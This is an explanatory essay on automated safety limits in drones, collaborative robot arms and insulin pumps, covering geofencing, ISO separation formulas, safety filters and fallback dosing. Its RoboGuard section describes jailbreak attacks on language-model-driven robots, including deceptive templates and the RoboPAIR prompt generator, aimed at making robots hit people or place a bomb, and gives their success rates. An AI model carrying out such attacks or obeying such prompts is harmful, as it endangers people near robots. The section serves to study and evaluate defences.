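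A check before take-off cannot reveal a zone that comes into force ten minutes later. The pilot must respect zones throughout the flight, and the regulation makes no exception for a pilot who didn't know about one. By contrast, a company that receives one of California's closure messages has two minutes to act.

### Should the drone refuse?

The Chinese company DJI, a leading maker of consumer drones, introduced a geofencing system in 2013 that compared the drone's position with a map of restricted places. DJI updated the system two years later and told Fortune (2015) that its drones would "by default" not take off in or enter places that raised safety or security concerns. Users with verified accounts could unlock some of these places themselves but had to apply to DJI to unlock others.

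On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped blocking its drones from flying in restricted areas in the United States. DJI (2025) said that its apps would show the FAA's official map instead of DJI's, and that former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots now get an alert, which they can dismiss. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* lists airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires among the places affected. DJI had made similar changes in Britain and several EU countries in 2024.

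In a follow-up post, DJI gave several reasons. Aviation authorities hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade none had required geofencing. They had chosen pilot training, quick digital approvals, and Remote ID, which makes drones broadcast the equivalent of a licence plate, instead. DJI's old map didn't always match the FAA's, which confused pilots. Pilots who got instant approval from the FAA's automated system still had to wait for a DJI employee to unlock the drone, which could hold up police and rescue teams.

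DJI removed its no-fly zones at a bad time. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) noted that drones were interfering with the response to the Los Angeles wildfires. An unauthorised DJI drone had just hit a Super Scooper, an aircraft that drops water on fires. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) suggested that the collision cast doubt on whether some pilots can follow the rules.

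The collision is weaker evidence for barriers than it seems, because it happened on 9 January, four days before the change, when the old system was still in place. Barriers may still be useful, since nobody counts the pilots who reach a fire, find that their drone won't take off, and go home. DJI's claim that its European changes brought "no evidence of increased risk" also lacks data, as the company gave no figures. Its statement that the system had always been for education and not enforcement is hard to reconcile with what it told Fortune.

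DJI's best argument for removing its barrier is that it could delay a rescue team with a valid approval, enforcing the company's map instead of the law. That problem is a reason to connect the barrier to the FAA's approval system, so that an approval unlocks the drone automatically. DJI doesn't explain in its posts why it removed the barrier instead.

Warnings combined with Remote ID work much like the hospital override in the last section, because the pilot can go ahead and the authorities may investigate afterwards. This seems reasonable over a park, where a flight that shouldn't have happened usually does little harm, but much less reasonable at the end of a runway. Blocking drones from a small number of permanent sites such as runways, with automatic unlocking and an override for emergency services, would probably inconvenience few people. It would not help much with wildfires unless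 drones received new boundaries within minutes.

Warnings also work only if a pilot can act on them. The European regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, so an on-screen alert is no use during one. The drone's own software has to respond to the boundary, so for these flights there is largely no choice to make between a barrier and a warning.

### Part 108 in the United States

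US companies have so far needed case-by-case exemptions to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), published on 7 August, proposes replacing these exemptions with general rules, known as Part 108. The rules are not yet law. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026), the White House office that reviews regulations has had the final version since 10 July 2026, and the FAA's legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December.

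The details could still change, but probably not by much. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026), the transport department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, says the published proposal is "very much what's coming".

The FAA's proposed rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight would require operators to get approval for the area in which they intend to fly, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025). Flights would generally have to stay below 400 feet (122 metres), and DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) gives a maximum speed of 87 knots and a maximum weight of 1,320 pounds. Within these limits, the rules would depend mainly on the population density below, which the proposal divides into five categories, from remote land in Category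 1 to the downtowns of major cities in Category 5. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an operator with only a permit could fly over Categories 1 to 3, while Categories 4 and 5 would require a certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight. Nobody could fly over large open-air gatherings such as concerts.

The FAA's proposed categories would give operators less to calculate and less to dispute than SORA does. For example, adding a parachute to a drone would not lower a town from Category 4 to Category 3. The FAA also proposes a single reference map for population, LandScan USA from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). This would prevent operators from choosing the dataset that shows the fewest people. But if the map misses a new housing estate, every operator will underestimate the population there.

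In May, the FAA (2026) separately proposed letting applicants request a drone flight restriction over a particular site if they show that it is necessary for aviation safety, the protection of people and property on the ground, or national or homeland security. The proposal also lists the flights that could continue inside the restricted area. These restrictions would be closer to European zones, though Article 15 also allows zones for privacy and the environment.

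The population categories would even affect who gives way in the air. As Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, describes the proposal, Part 108 drones would normally have right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. Written as a rule, with ∨ for "or":

drone gives way ⇔ the other aircraft broadcasts its position ∨ it is taking off or landing ∨ both are in Class B or C airspace ∨ the area below is Category 5

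Suppose a helicopter that isn't broadcasting its position crosses from Category 4 into Category 5, outside the Class B and C airspace around busier airports. The pilot has to give way to drones until she crosses the boundary, after which they have to give way to her. She cannot see the boundary from the cockpit, and she may not see the drone either.

Many commenters told the FAA that rules that vary by area would cause confusion, and the agency reopened comments for two weeks in early 2026 to hear more about right of way. Dropping the population exception would give the helicopter pilot one less boundary to track, but she would have to give way to drones over city centres too. Making drones give way everywhere would be simpler for her, but it would require every drone to detect aircraft that broadcast nothing.

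## Robot arms near people: a permission computed from distance and speed

The controller of a robot arm can recalculate many times a second whether the arm may move, whereas a drone operator works out the risk class before the flight. Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm may keep moving only while everyone is beyond a minimum distance from it. That distance depends on how fast the arm and the person are moving and how quickly the arm can stop.

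### The separation formula

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the method in *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, a technical specification better known as ISO/TS 15066. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, reproduce its formula for the protective separation distance:

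S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person can travel while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far the robot travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, or how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

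The arm may move if the measured distance S is at least S_p. As *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains, this applies to everyone in the shared workspace and to all moving parts of the robot, so the arm's elbow counts as well as its gripper.

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s, the speed the specification assumes when no sensor measures it. (Within half a metre the assumed speed rises to 2.0 m/s, according to Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*.) The arm moves towards her at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds, at an average speed of 0.5 m/s. With 0.2 metres for C, Z_d and Z_r together,

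S_p = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m

More than half of this distance is how far the person walks before the arm stops, which the robot's designer can reduce only by making the arm react or stop sooner.

A slower arm needs less room. With the same brakes, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s stops in 0.15 seconds and may continue until the person is 0.69 metres away. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) therefore turns the condition into a speed limit. If a is the arm's deceleration, T_r its reaction time, v_h the person's speed and A the allowances, solving the formula for the arm's speed gives

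v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(S − A)) − a·T_r − v_h

A cruder version uses three zones. In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the arm runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when she enters the yellow zone, and stops when she enters the red one.

The specification also lets the controller use measured speeds instead of fixed ones. S_h covers the next 0.4 seconds, and a person who is standing still might step forward in that time. The designer therefore needs a limit on how quickly people start moving as well as a measurement of their current speed. Using current speed alone would set S_h to zero for a person standing still and reduce the distance to 0.45 metres.

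The distance can also be shortened by identifying what is approaching. Most sensors cannot tell a person from a driverless cart, so the arm slows down for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a shorter distance for carts, because hitting one costs only money. They found that thermal cameras could detect a person up to four metres away. But clothing, helmets and goggles hide some body heat, so a worker could look colder than expected. The arm should probably treat any unidentified object as a person.

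A wrong input can make the formula's separation distance too short. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres, before any allowance for the sensor, for the UR10e, a common collaborative arm, at 5 m/s with a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 100 milliseconds. The calculation uses a stopping distance of 0.05 metres, but braking at a constant rate from 5 m/s over 100 milliseconds takes 0.25 metres. Correcting this raises the total to about 0.44 metres, nearly twice the published figure.

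### From specification to standard

ISO has since moved most of the specification's requirements into the second part of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. In ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the separation distance is in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and report that the original formulas moved to this annex. The main text also links the method more explicitly to reliability requirements for safety functions.

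The 2025 standard sensibly avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application, including the tool, workpiece and task, can be tested as collaborative. The same arm may be harmless holding a sponge and dangerous holding a blade.

The intrusion distance C comes from a separate standard, ISO 13855. The robot standard makes only the 2010 edition of that standard binding, although ISO (2024) has published a newer one with its own clause on speed and separation control. An engineer can therefore comply with the current robot standard while using an older method to calculate C.

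### What old data costs in metres

The reaction time has to include the sensor's delay, as it does in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*. If the arm in the example acts on data that is 0.2 seconds older, its reaction time rises from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds:

| Part of the distance | Original data | Data 0.2 s older |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
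| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 1.61 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres to the required separation, because the person and the arm are approaching each other at 2.6 m/s. If the latest measured distance between them is 1.3 metres, the arm may continue with the original delay but not with the longer one.

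The extra delay is dangerous when the controller doesn't account for it. The controller then lets the arm continue until the reading falls to 1.09 metres, by which time the person is really 0.57 metres away. Even if the measured positions were exact, she and the arm would collide while the arm was still moving at about 0.57 m/s. A controller that accounted for the delay could keep the distance at 1.09 metres by limiting the arm to about 0.48 m/s, which would halve its speed.

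Camera systems can have much longer delays. Bricher and Müller tested four neural networks that locate people in images from a depth camera, and measured maximum delays of 305 to 812 milliseconds between seeing a person and slowing the arm. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.49 to 1.30 metres in that time. Bricher and Müller add only about 5 millimetres for the robot's own movement, based on the time it takes to read its joint positions. This looks too low, because an arm at its full speed of 1.6 m/s could move much farther before slowing down.

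They then had a KUKA arm tighten three screws on an engine block while somebody worked beside it. The task took 27.0 seconds with an ordinary laser scanner, and 35.1 seconds with no sensor and the arm always at its lowest permitted speed. It took 22.8 seconds with both the slowest and the fastest neural networks. The slowest network probably made up for its delay by being more precise, as it located body parts to within 7 to 15 centimetres. The two networks that looked for whole bodies had errors of 33 to 77 centimetres and took about 25 seconds. So fresher data is not always better if it is less accurate. But the trial involved one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller describe their work as a feasibility study rather than a certified safety system.

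### When the arm may touch someone

A person who holds a part while the arm fastens it cannot stay a metre away. For such tasks the standard offers power and force limiting, which allows contact if the force and pressure stay below limits that differ by body part. The standard distinguishes transient contact, in which the arm strikes a body part that can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the arm traps the body part, for example against a table.

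These limits can also become a speed limit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning* treats the body region as a spring and caps the energy that a collision may transfer to it. If F is the maximum force, k the stiffness of the body region, and m_r and m_h the effective masses of the robot and the body region, then

v ≤ F / √(k·μ), where μ = m_r·m_h / (m_r + m_h)

With invented values of 120 newtons for F, 20,000 newtons per metre for k, and effective masses of 10 kilograms for the robot and 40 kilograms for the body region, the speed limit is 0.30 m/s. If the robot's effective mass were 60 kilograms, the limit would fall to 0.17 m/s.

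Pressure has to be checked separately because it depends on the shape of the tool. A force of 120 newtons produces ten times as much pressure through a corner of one square centimetre as through a flat pad of ten square centimetres. The standard therefore suggests rounded edges and larger or softer surfaces, and requires integrators, the companies that install robots for a particular job, to measure the forces and pressures.

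For their screwing task, Bricher and Müller measured collisions at five speeds and used the limits for trapped body parts to derive maximum speeds of 50 mm/s near the head or lower legs, 100 mm/s near the chest, arms or hands, and 200 mm/s near the thighs. Their arm could otherwise move at 1600 mm/s. They combined the two methods, which makes sense because the arm can then work quickly while people are far away and, before they come within reach, slow to a speed at which contact is permitted.

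The limits are based on the onset of pain, which usually comes before injury, so they leave some margin. Hartmann and colleagues describe the original tables as pain thresholds for 29 body regions. The pressure values come from experiments at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. These experiments are weaker evidence about a worker with brittle bones, or about someone who jerks away from the arm and falls. Hartmann and colleagues also found that the 2025 standard kept the 2016 values and put them in an informative annex, though the main text refers to them and requires a specific assessment of contact with the face or head.

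### Safety filters

A checker that can only allow or refuse a movement will sometimes stop an arm that merely needed to slow down. A safety filter instead replaces the proposed movement with the closest one that keeps the system in a safe set, meaning a set of states that it can always avoid leaving. The designer defines the set with a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. At every moment, the filter picks the movement u that minimises

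‖u − u_proposed‖²

subject to the condition

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. The condition allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts at h(0), it can never drop below h(0)·e^(−αt), which is never negative, so the system stays in the safe set. Engineers call h a control barrier function.

Suppose the arm has to stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, so that h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance between them in metres, and let α be 2 per second. At a distance of 0.9 metres, h is 0.4 and may fall by at most 0.8 metres per second. Suppose also that the person is standing still. If the planner, the software that proposes movements, outputs an approach speed of 0.6 m/s, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the planner outputs 1.0 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.8 m/s. If the person starts walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the arm has to retreat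 at 0.8 m/s or faster.

So the filter can start a movement that nobody proposed, unlike a component that only blocks forbidden actions. But if the arm has a wall behind it, no movement satisfies the condition, and the system needs a separate fallback. The example also assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. For a real arm, h must account for braking. The designer could try to do this by building h from S − S_p. With old data, the filter overestimates h, just as the separation rule overestimates the distance.

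"As little as needed" also refers to the size of the change in u, not its effect on the arm's task. Changing the speed by 0.2 m/s may make little difference to an arm moving boxes but ruin a weld.

### RoboGuard

Separation rules and filters do not check whether the task itself is acceptable. Some newer robots use a language model to turn spoken or written requests into plans, and a request can be harmful even if the robot keeps its distance from people throughout. For example, a robot told to park in front of an emergency exit could block it without coming near anyone.

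Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, developed a guardrail called RoboGuard that checks each plan in two stages. The designer first writes general rules in ordinary language. In the tests these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to avoid hazardous areas. The robot builds a map that records regions, the objects in them and the paths between them. A second language model, which never sees the user's request, reads the rules and the map and writes specific rules in temporal logic. If the map shows a person in region 2, it might write

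G ¬goto(region_2)

meaning that the robot must never go to region 2. In the second stage, ordinary software translates the proposed plan into the same logic and tests it against these rules. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out, and otherwise the safety rules determine what it does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the specific rules, but the proof cannot guarantee that the language model wrote the right ones.

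The RoboGuard tests covered seven kinds of harmful request, including knocking a shelf onto someone, colliding with a person and finding the most harmful place for a bomb. Each request was worded ten ways and tried in three types of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per attack. GPT-4o was both the planner and the model that wrote the rules. The table shows how often the harmful requests succeeded.

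| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, a program that writes deceptive prompts for robots | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full access to RoboGuard's rules and map | not applicable | 5.2% |

The explicit reasoning before each rule cut the attack success rate from 12.8 per cent to 4.3 per cent in one set of environments. Some of the remaining failures came from objects with more than one use, such as a hammer that could serve as a weapon.

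On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR attacks succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it, and the robot completed all ten safe tasks. With so few trials, the true attack success rate with RoboGuard could still be about 8 per cent, even if the trials were independent. RoboGuard could also wrongly block a quarter of safe requests and still pass all ten tasks. The robot was a vehicle that drives between regions, so the results support checks on where a robot goes more than checks on how an arm moves near someone's hands.

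RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. In one test, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore, and it added a rule against approaching the person only after the robot had found them. It would have no such rule for someone who walked in after the last map update. RoboGuard also could not replace the separation formula, because a language model that took one second to answer would add 2.6 metres to the distance in the example above.

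### Checks during the movement

A plan can pass every check and then become unsafe while the robot carries it out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate software layer that checks actions beforehand, monitors them as they happen, and can interrupt the robot, return it to an earlier state or hand control to a person. In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during the task, it reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100 to 22.2 per cent.

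Qin and colleagues also compared the new layer with simpler methods, including a two-stage guardrail modelled on RoboGuard. All the methods were equally good at stopping bad actions in advance, but the new layer detected 61.3 per cent of violations during execution and the others detected none. This comparison slightly understates RoboGuard's abilities. In its own tests it responded to a newly discovered person, though it reacts to changes in the map and doesn't monitor the movement itself. The result still supports checking more than once. But an arm that continues unsafely in a fifth of such cases would be unacceptable beside a worker unless a separation monitor or a force limit could also stop it.

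A planner's own refusals are weak protection. In SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household tasks cited by Qin and colleagues, the most cautious system refused only 10 per cent of hazardous requests. The benchmark first appeared in late 2024, so newer planners may do better.

### Hot coffee

If an arm carries an open mug of hot coffee past a seated worker, the separation formula treats the mug like any other part of the robot, but spilled coffee keeps moving after the arm stops. Force limits don't help either, because hot coffee can scald someone with hardly any force.

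The protective stop can cause the spill. Braking from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 seconds tilts the coffee's surface by about 19 degrees. In a mug eight centimetres wide, the coffee rises about 1.4 centimetres on the side facing the direction of travel, and sloshing may lift it further. If the arm was moving towards the worker, the coffee spills towards her.

ISO's introduction to the 2025 standard illustrates that the load matters by contrasting a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. But the standard doesn't cover hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid. It also excludes consumer robots and workplaces open to the public, so it doesn't apply to a robot that serves coffee in a home or a café.

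A designer could add a rule for the load:

open container, contents not known to be cold ⇒ must not pass over a person

With the words "not known to be cold", the rule applies even when the arm has not worked out the temperature. A language model could suggest similar rules for knives or heavy boxes, and Ravichandran and colleagues mention earlier work by Brunke and others that generates constraints this way. A safety filter could then enforce the rule, with h as the horizontal distance between the mug and the person minus a margin. This division of work seems promising because the language model only has to choose the constraint, and the fast software enforces it. But if the model mistakes a pan of hot oil for an empty one, even a filter that works correctly will enforce the wrong rule.

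The load also affects the required separation distance. If the arm takes one second to stop, the coffee tilts by only about 6 degrees, but the distance grows from 1.09 to 2.56 metres. Carrying the mug at 0.3 m/s would be better, because the arm could then stop just as gently in 0.3 seconds and would need only 0.92 metres.

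## Insulin pumps: dosing when the glucose reading is old, missing or wrong

An insulin pump that loses its glucose readings has no option as safe as stopping is for a robot arm that loses track of a person. Too much or too little insulin can harm the wearer.

Insulin is the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and people with type 1 diabetes make little or none of it. They usually aim to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A person whose glucose falls well below 70 may have a seizure or lose consciousness. After many hours without insulin, glucose climbs and the blood turns acidic, a potentially fatal condition called diabetic ketoacidosis.

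### What the algorithm may do alone

A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where levels lag a few minutes behind those in the blood. It sends each reading by radio to an algorithm, which calculates a dose for the pump to deliver. In the Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump that sticks to the skin, this happens every five minutes. According to Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025), the algorithm predicts glucose an hour ahead and uses the prediction to adjust the next small dose. It always pauses insulin after a reading below 60. If the reading at 11:00 is 58, the pump delivers nothing at 11:05.

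These small doses replace basal insulin, the steady background supply that the body needs even without food. The Omnipod 5 may raise, lower or pause this supply without the wearer's approval, but the wearer has to request a bolus, a larger single dose, for each meal.

Some pumps have wider permissions. Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology* describes an algorithm that can also give correction boluses when it predicts that glucose will exceed a threshold. In a leaflet on Control-IQ, Cambridge University Hospitals say that an automatic correction is only 60 per cent of the full calculated dose. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G can give a correction as often as every five minutes.

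All three systems leave the meal bolus to the wearer. This makes sense because the right dose depends on what she is about to eat, which the sensor can't detect. A bolus is also hard to undo. In a trial of the Omnipod 5 in adults with type 2 diabetes, one participant asked for more insulin than a meal required. The algorithm stopped delivery an hour later as glucose fell, but the participant still had a severe low, according to a regulatory summary reproduced by Innolitics.

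### How old may a reading be?

As with the drone's camera images, the age of a glucose reading is now − t, where t is the time the sensor took the reading, even if a radio fault delays its arrival.

An age limit follows from how fast glucose can change. Suppose it changes by at most r mg/dL per minute. If the newest reading is g, the true value now lies between

g − r × age and g + r × age

With r at 2, if a reading from 20 minutes ago was 100, the wearer's glucose could now be anywhere from 60 to 140. At 140 the wearer may need a little more insulin, but 60 is dangerously low and more insulin would lower it further.

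To be sure that glucose is still above 70, the pump needs age ≤ (g − 70)/r. To be sure that it is still below 180, it needs age ≤ (180 − g)/r. With r at 2, this gives:

| Reading (mg/dL) | Certainly above 70 for | Certainly below 180 for |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 100 | 15 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 140 | 35 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 170 | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |

The limit therefore depends on both the action and the reading. A reading of 80 soon becomes too old to justify giving insulin, but it remains a good reason to withhold extra insulin long after that. The limit also depends heavily on r. The MiniMed 780G lets wearers set an alert for rises of up to 5 mg/dL per minute. If glucose fell that fast, it would drop from 100 to 70 in six minutes.

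The same reasoning lengthens a robot arm's safe distance when its data is old, but an arm stops within a second, whereas insulin keeps working for hours. A dose therefore has to be safe for the glucose level an hour from now as well as the present one. At 2 mg/dL per minute, glucose could fall by 120 mg/dL in that hour, so a worst-case rule would forbid insulin even at a fresh reading of 180 mg/dL, and no pump could work under it. Algorithms instead predict the likely glucose level and keep each automatic dose small.

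Acting on one old reading is less dangerous when each dose is small. A background rate of 0.6 units an hour comes to 0.05 units every five minutes. If one unit lowers the wearer's glucose by 50 mg/dL (an illustrative figure, since the effect varies widely), each dose lowers it by 2.5 mg/dL. Four such doses over 20 minutes lower it by 10 mg/dL, or by 40 mg/dL if the pump delivers four times the background rate. The danger comes mainly from repeating a raised dose without a new reading, so designers need to limit how long a pump may do that.

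### When the readings stop

If the Omnipod 5 receives no glucose readings for 20 minutes, it enters a state called "Automated: Limited". Every five minutes, it compares the rate the wearer has programmed for manual use with the rate the algorithm has learned from her recent insulin use, and delivers the lower of the two. If it had already paused insulin when the readings stopped, it continues the pause until an hour has passed, then resumes at the lower rate.

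When glucose readings are missing, the MiniMed 780G switches to a fixed insulin rate based on past delivery, which Medtronic chose to minimise the risk of low blood glucose.

| | Omnipod 5 | MiniMed 780G |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback dose | lower of the programmed and learned rates | fixed rate from delivery history |
| Time limit | none | four hours, then the programmed rates |
| What the wearer sees | "Limited" on the screen, and an alarm after an hour | dashes in place of the reading, an alert if the signal stays lost, and a countdown to manual mode |
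| Return to full automation | when a reading arrives | when readings return, but after a switch to manual mode the wearer must also enter a blood test |

Tandem Diabetes Care's *Responsible Use* warns wearers more generally that the system can't adjust insulin while the pump isn't receiving sensor readings.

In December 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a legal class for algorithms of this kind. When it authorised the first one, Tandem's Control-IQ, it warned that lost communication between devices could lead to incorrect insulin delivery, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*. The rules for the class, which Innolitics reproduces, require manufacturers to document that "safe therapy is maintained" when communication fails or resumes. They don't specify a number of minutes or a fallback dose, so one pump can stay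 in its fallback indefinitely while another leaves it after four hours.

The MiniMed 780G returns to programmed rates that may be months old and may no longer suit the wearer's needs. The Omnipod 5 takes the lower value, which guards against rates that have become too high but makes glucose more likely to drift upwards during a long gap in readings. Either approach seems acceptable for one night, but over several days the wearer would have to notice the problem and take over.

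Medtronic's MiniMed 780G won't start automated dosing until the wearer has saved a set of manual rates for it to fall back on. Without them, a pump that dropped into manual mode would deliver no background insulin and display no message about the missing rates.

### Stopping is also a dose

Giving no insulin when there is no reading is still a treatment decision. Suppose a man rolls onto his sensor at midnight and blocks the signal until seven. A pump that stopped when the readings did would leave him without insulin for seven hours. A pump that continued its last dose could be just as dangerous. If it had tripled his background rate from one unit an hour to three because of a late snack, the extra two units would lower his glucose by about 100 mg/dL every hour, using the earlier figure of 50 per unit. The ordinary background rate is a reasonable compromise because it is meant to keep glucose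 roughly level in someone who isn't eating.

The Omnipod 5 limits a pause to one hour for a similar reason. If the last reading was 65 mg/dL, pausing insulin was right. But glucose rising at 2 mg/dL per minute could reach 185 mg/dL an hour later, so the old reading no longer justifies withholding insulin. A decision to refuse a dose therefore needs to expire, just as a decision to allow one does.

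Another pump, the Tandem Mobi, was recalled because some units detected blockages that did not exist and suspended insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that Tandem had linked 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths to the fault by 28 October 2026. Suspending delivery makes sense when the blockage is real, because insulin isn't getting through anyway and the wearer has to fix the problem. But when the alarm is false, the pump withholds insulin that would have reached the wearer, and if she is asleep, it could be hours before anyone restarts it.

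### What an hour without automation costs

Some gaps are unavoidable, such as the warm-up of a new sensor, during which the Omnipod 5 also enters its Limited state. If a sensor needs two hours to warm up and lasts ten days, warm-ups alone take up 0.8 per cent of the time. Other gaps depend on where the user wears the devices, and Insulet recommends keeping the pump and sensor within line of sight of each other. The total time without readings is a poor guide to the risk, because a single gap of an hour triggers the fallback but twelve separate gaps of five minutes do not.

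Trials give an indirect estimate of how much glucose control wearers lose when automation stops. In Insulet's main US trial, 240 people with type 1 diabetes spent two weeks on their usual treatment and then three months on the Omnipod 5. The share of time their glucose was between 70 and 180 rose from 52.5 to 68 per cent in children, and from 64.7 to 73.9 per cent in adolescents and adults. If wearers returned to their old level of control whenever automation stopped, each hour without it would mean about nine fewer minutes in the target range for a child, and five to six fewer for an adolescent or adult.

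The true harm could be smaller, because the trial had no control group and the participants may have improved partly because they were in a trial. It could also be greater, because nearly all of them had used a glucose sensor before, so many could probably see their readings during the two weeks of usual treatment and correct high glucose themselves. In a gap, a Dexcom sensor that has lost contact only with the pump may still send readings to the wearer's phone, but if the sensor itself has failed, she has to prick her finger. She may be asleep in either case. The average also gives little information about the rare nights when a long gap follows a large dose, which account for most of the danger.

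### The Libre 3 recall

A limit on data age does not protect against a sensor that sends wrong readings on time. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low. The company traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. A person who trusts a falsely low reading may eat sugar unnecessarily or skip insulin she needs.

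The reported injuries rose over the following weeks:

- By 14 November 2025, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*. Abbott's announcement puts 57 of the injuries and none of the deaths in the United States.
- By 7 January 2026, the total was 860 serious injuries and still seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, which put the recall in the agency's most serious class.

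These numbers are hard to interpret. Abbott describes the events as "potentially associated" with the fault, and people with diabetes also have dangerous highs when their sensors work. The 124 additional injuries may include old ones that people reported only after hearing about the recall. Other cases reach the manufacturer late or never. Slovenske novice's *Naprava bi jim morala rešiti življenje, a jih je ubila!*, which draws on NBC News reporting, describes a lawsuit by a man whose father died eight days before Abbott's announcement. The claim is unproven, but the first count could easily have missed a death that recent.

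We can estimate a rough rate only for the United States. Abbott estimated that about half of the 3 million sensors had expired or been used, so the 57 reported injuries work out to at least one for every 26,000 sensors used. We can't tell how many of the remaining sensors were faulty, or how many injuries went unreported.

The counts also don't separate people with automated pumps from people who dose themselves. The Omnipod 5 works with the Libre 3 Plus, and Insulet warns that false lows can make the pump withhold insulin long enough to cause ketoacidosis or death. The recall figures don't show how often that happened. An automated pump removes one chance to catch the error, because nobody has to look at the reading before the pump acts on it.

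An earlier recall involved the opposite fault, Libre 3 sensors that could read too high. The FDA listed two injuries and no deaths, but it described the number of faulty sensors as small, so the low count doesn't show that false highs are safer. With an automated pump, a false high may be the more urgent danger because it leads the pump to give extra insulin.

### Plausibility checks

The simplest plausibility checks reject values that are impossible or that change too quickly. If one reading is 140 mg/dL and the next, five minutes later, is 60, glucose would have to fall by 16 mg/dL per minute, so the sensor is probably wrong. The FDA's rules also require an algorithm to keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. But plausibility checks can miss a sensor that always reads 60 mg/dL too low, because its readings change at a normal speed and can stay within those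 bounds.

Other checks test whether glucose responds to insulin. If the Omnipod 5 has paused insulin or delivered the maximum for a long time with little effect on the readings, it sounds an alarm and prompts the user to do a blood test. The MiniMed 780G prompts for one after seven hours at its maximum rate, or after three to six hours at its minimum. These checks can catch a sensor that is stuck on one value, or a leaking pump, whose delivery record is wrong even though the glucose readings are correct.

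They are much weaker against a constant error, because the algorithm works to bring the reading to its target. Suppose the target is 110. If the sensor reads 60 too low, the wearer's glucose is really 170 when the reading reaches 110. If the sensor reads 60 too high, her glucose is really 50 and she may be about to lose consciousness. In both cases the reading responds to insulin as expected, and the screen shows her glucose at the target.

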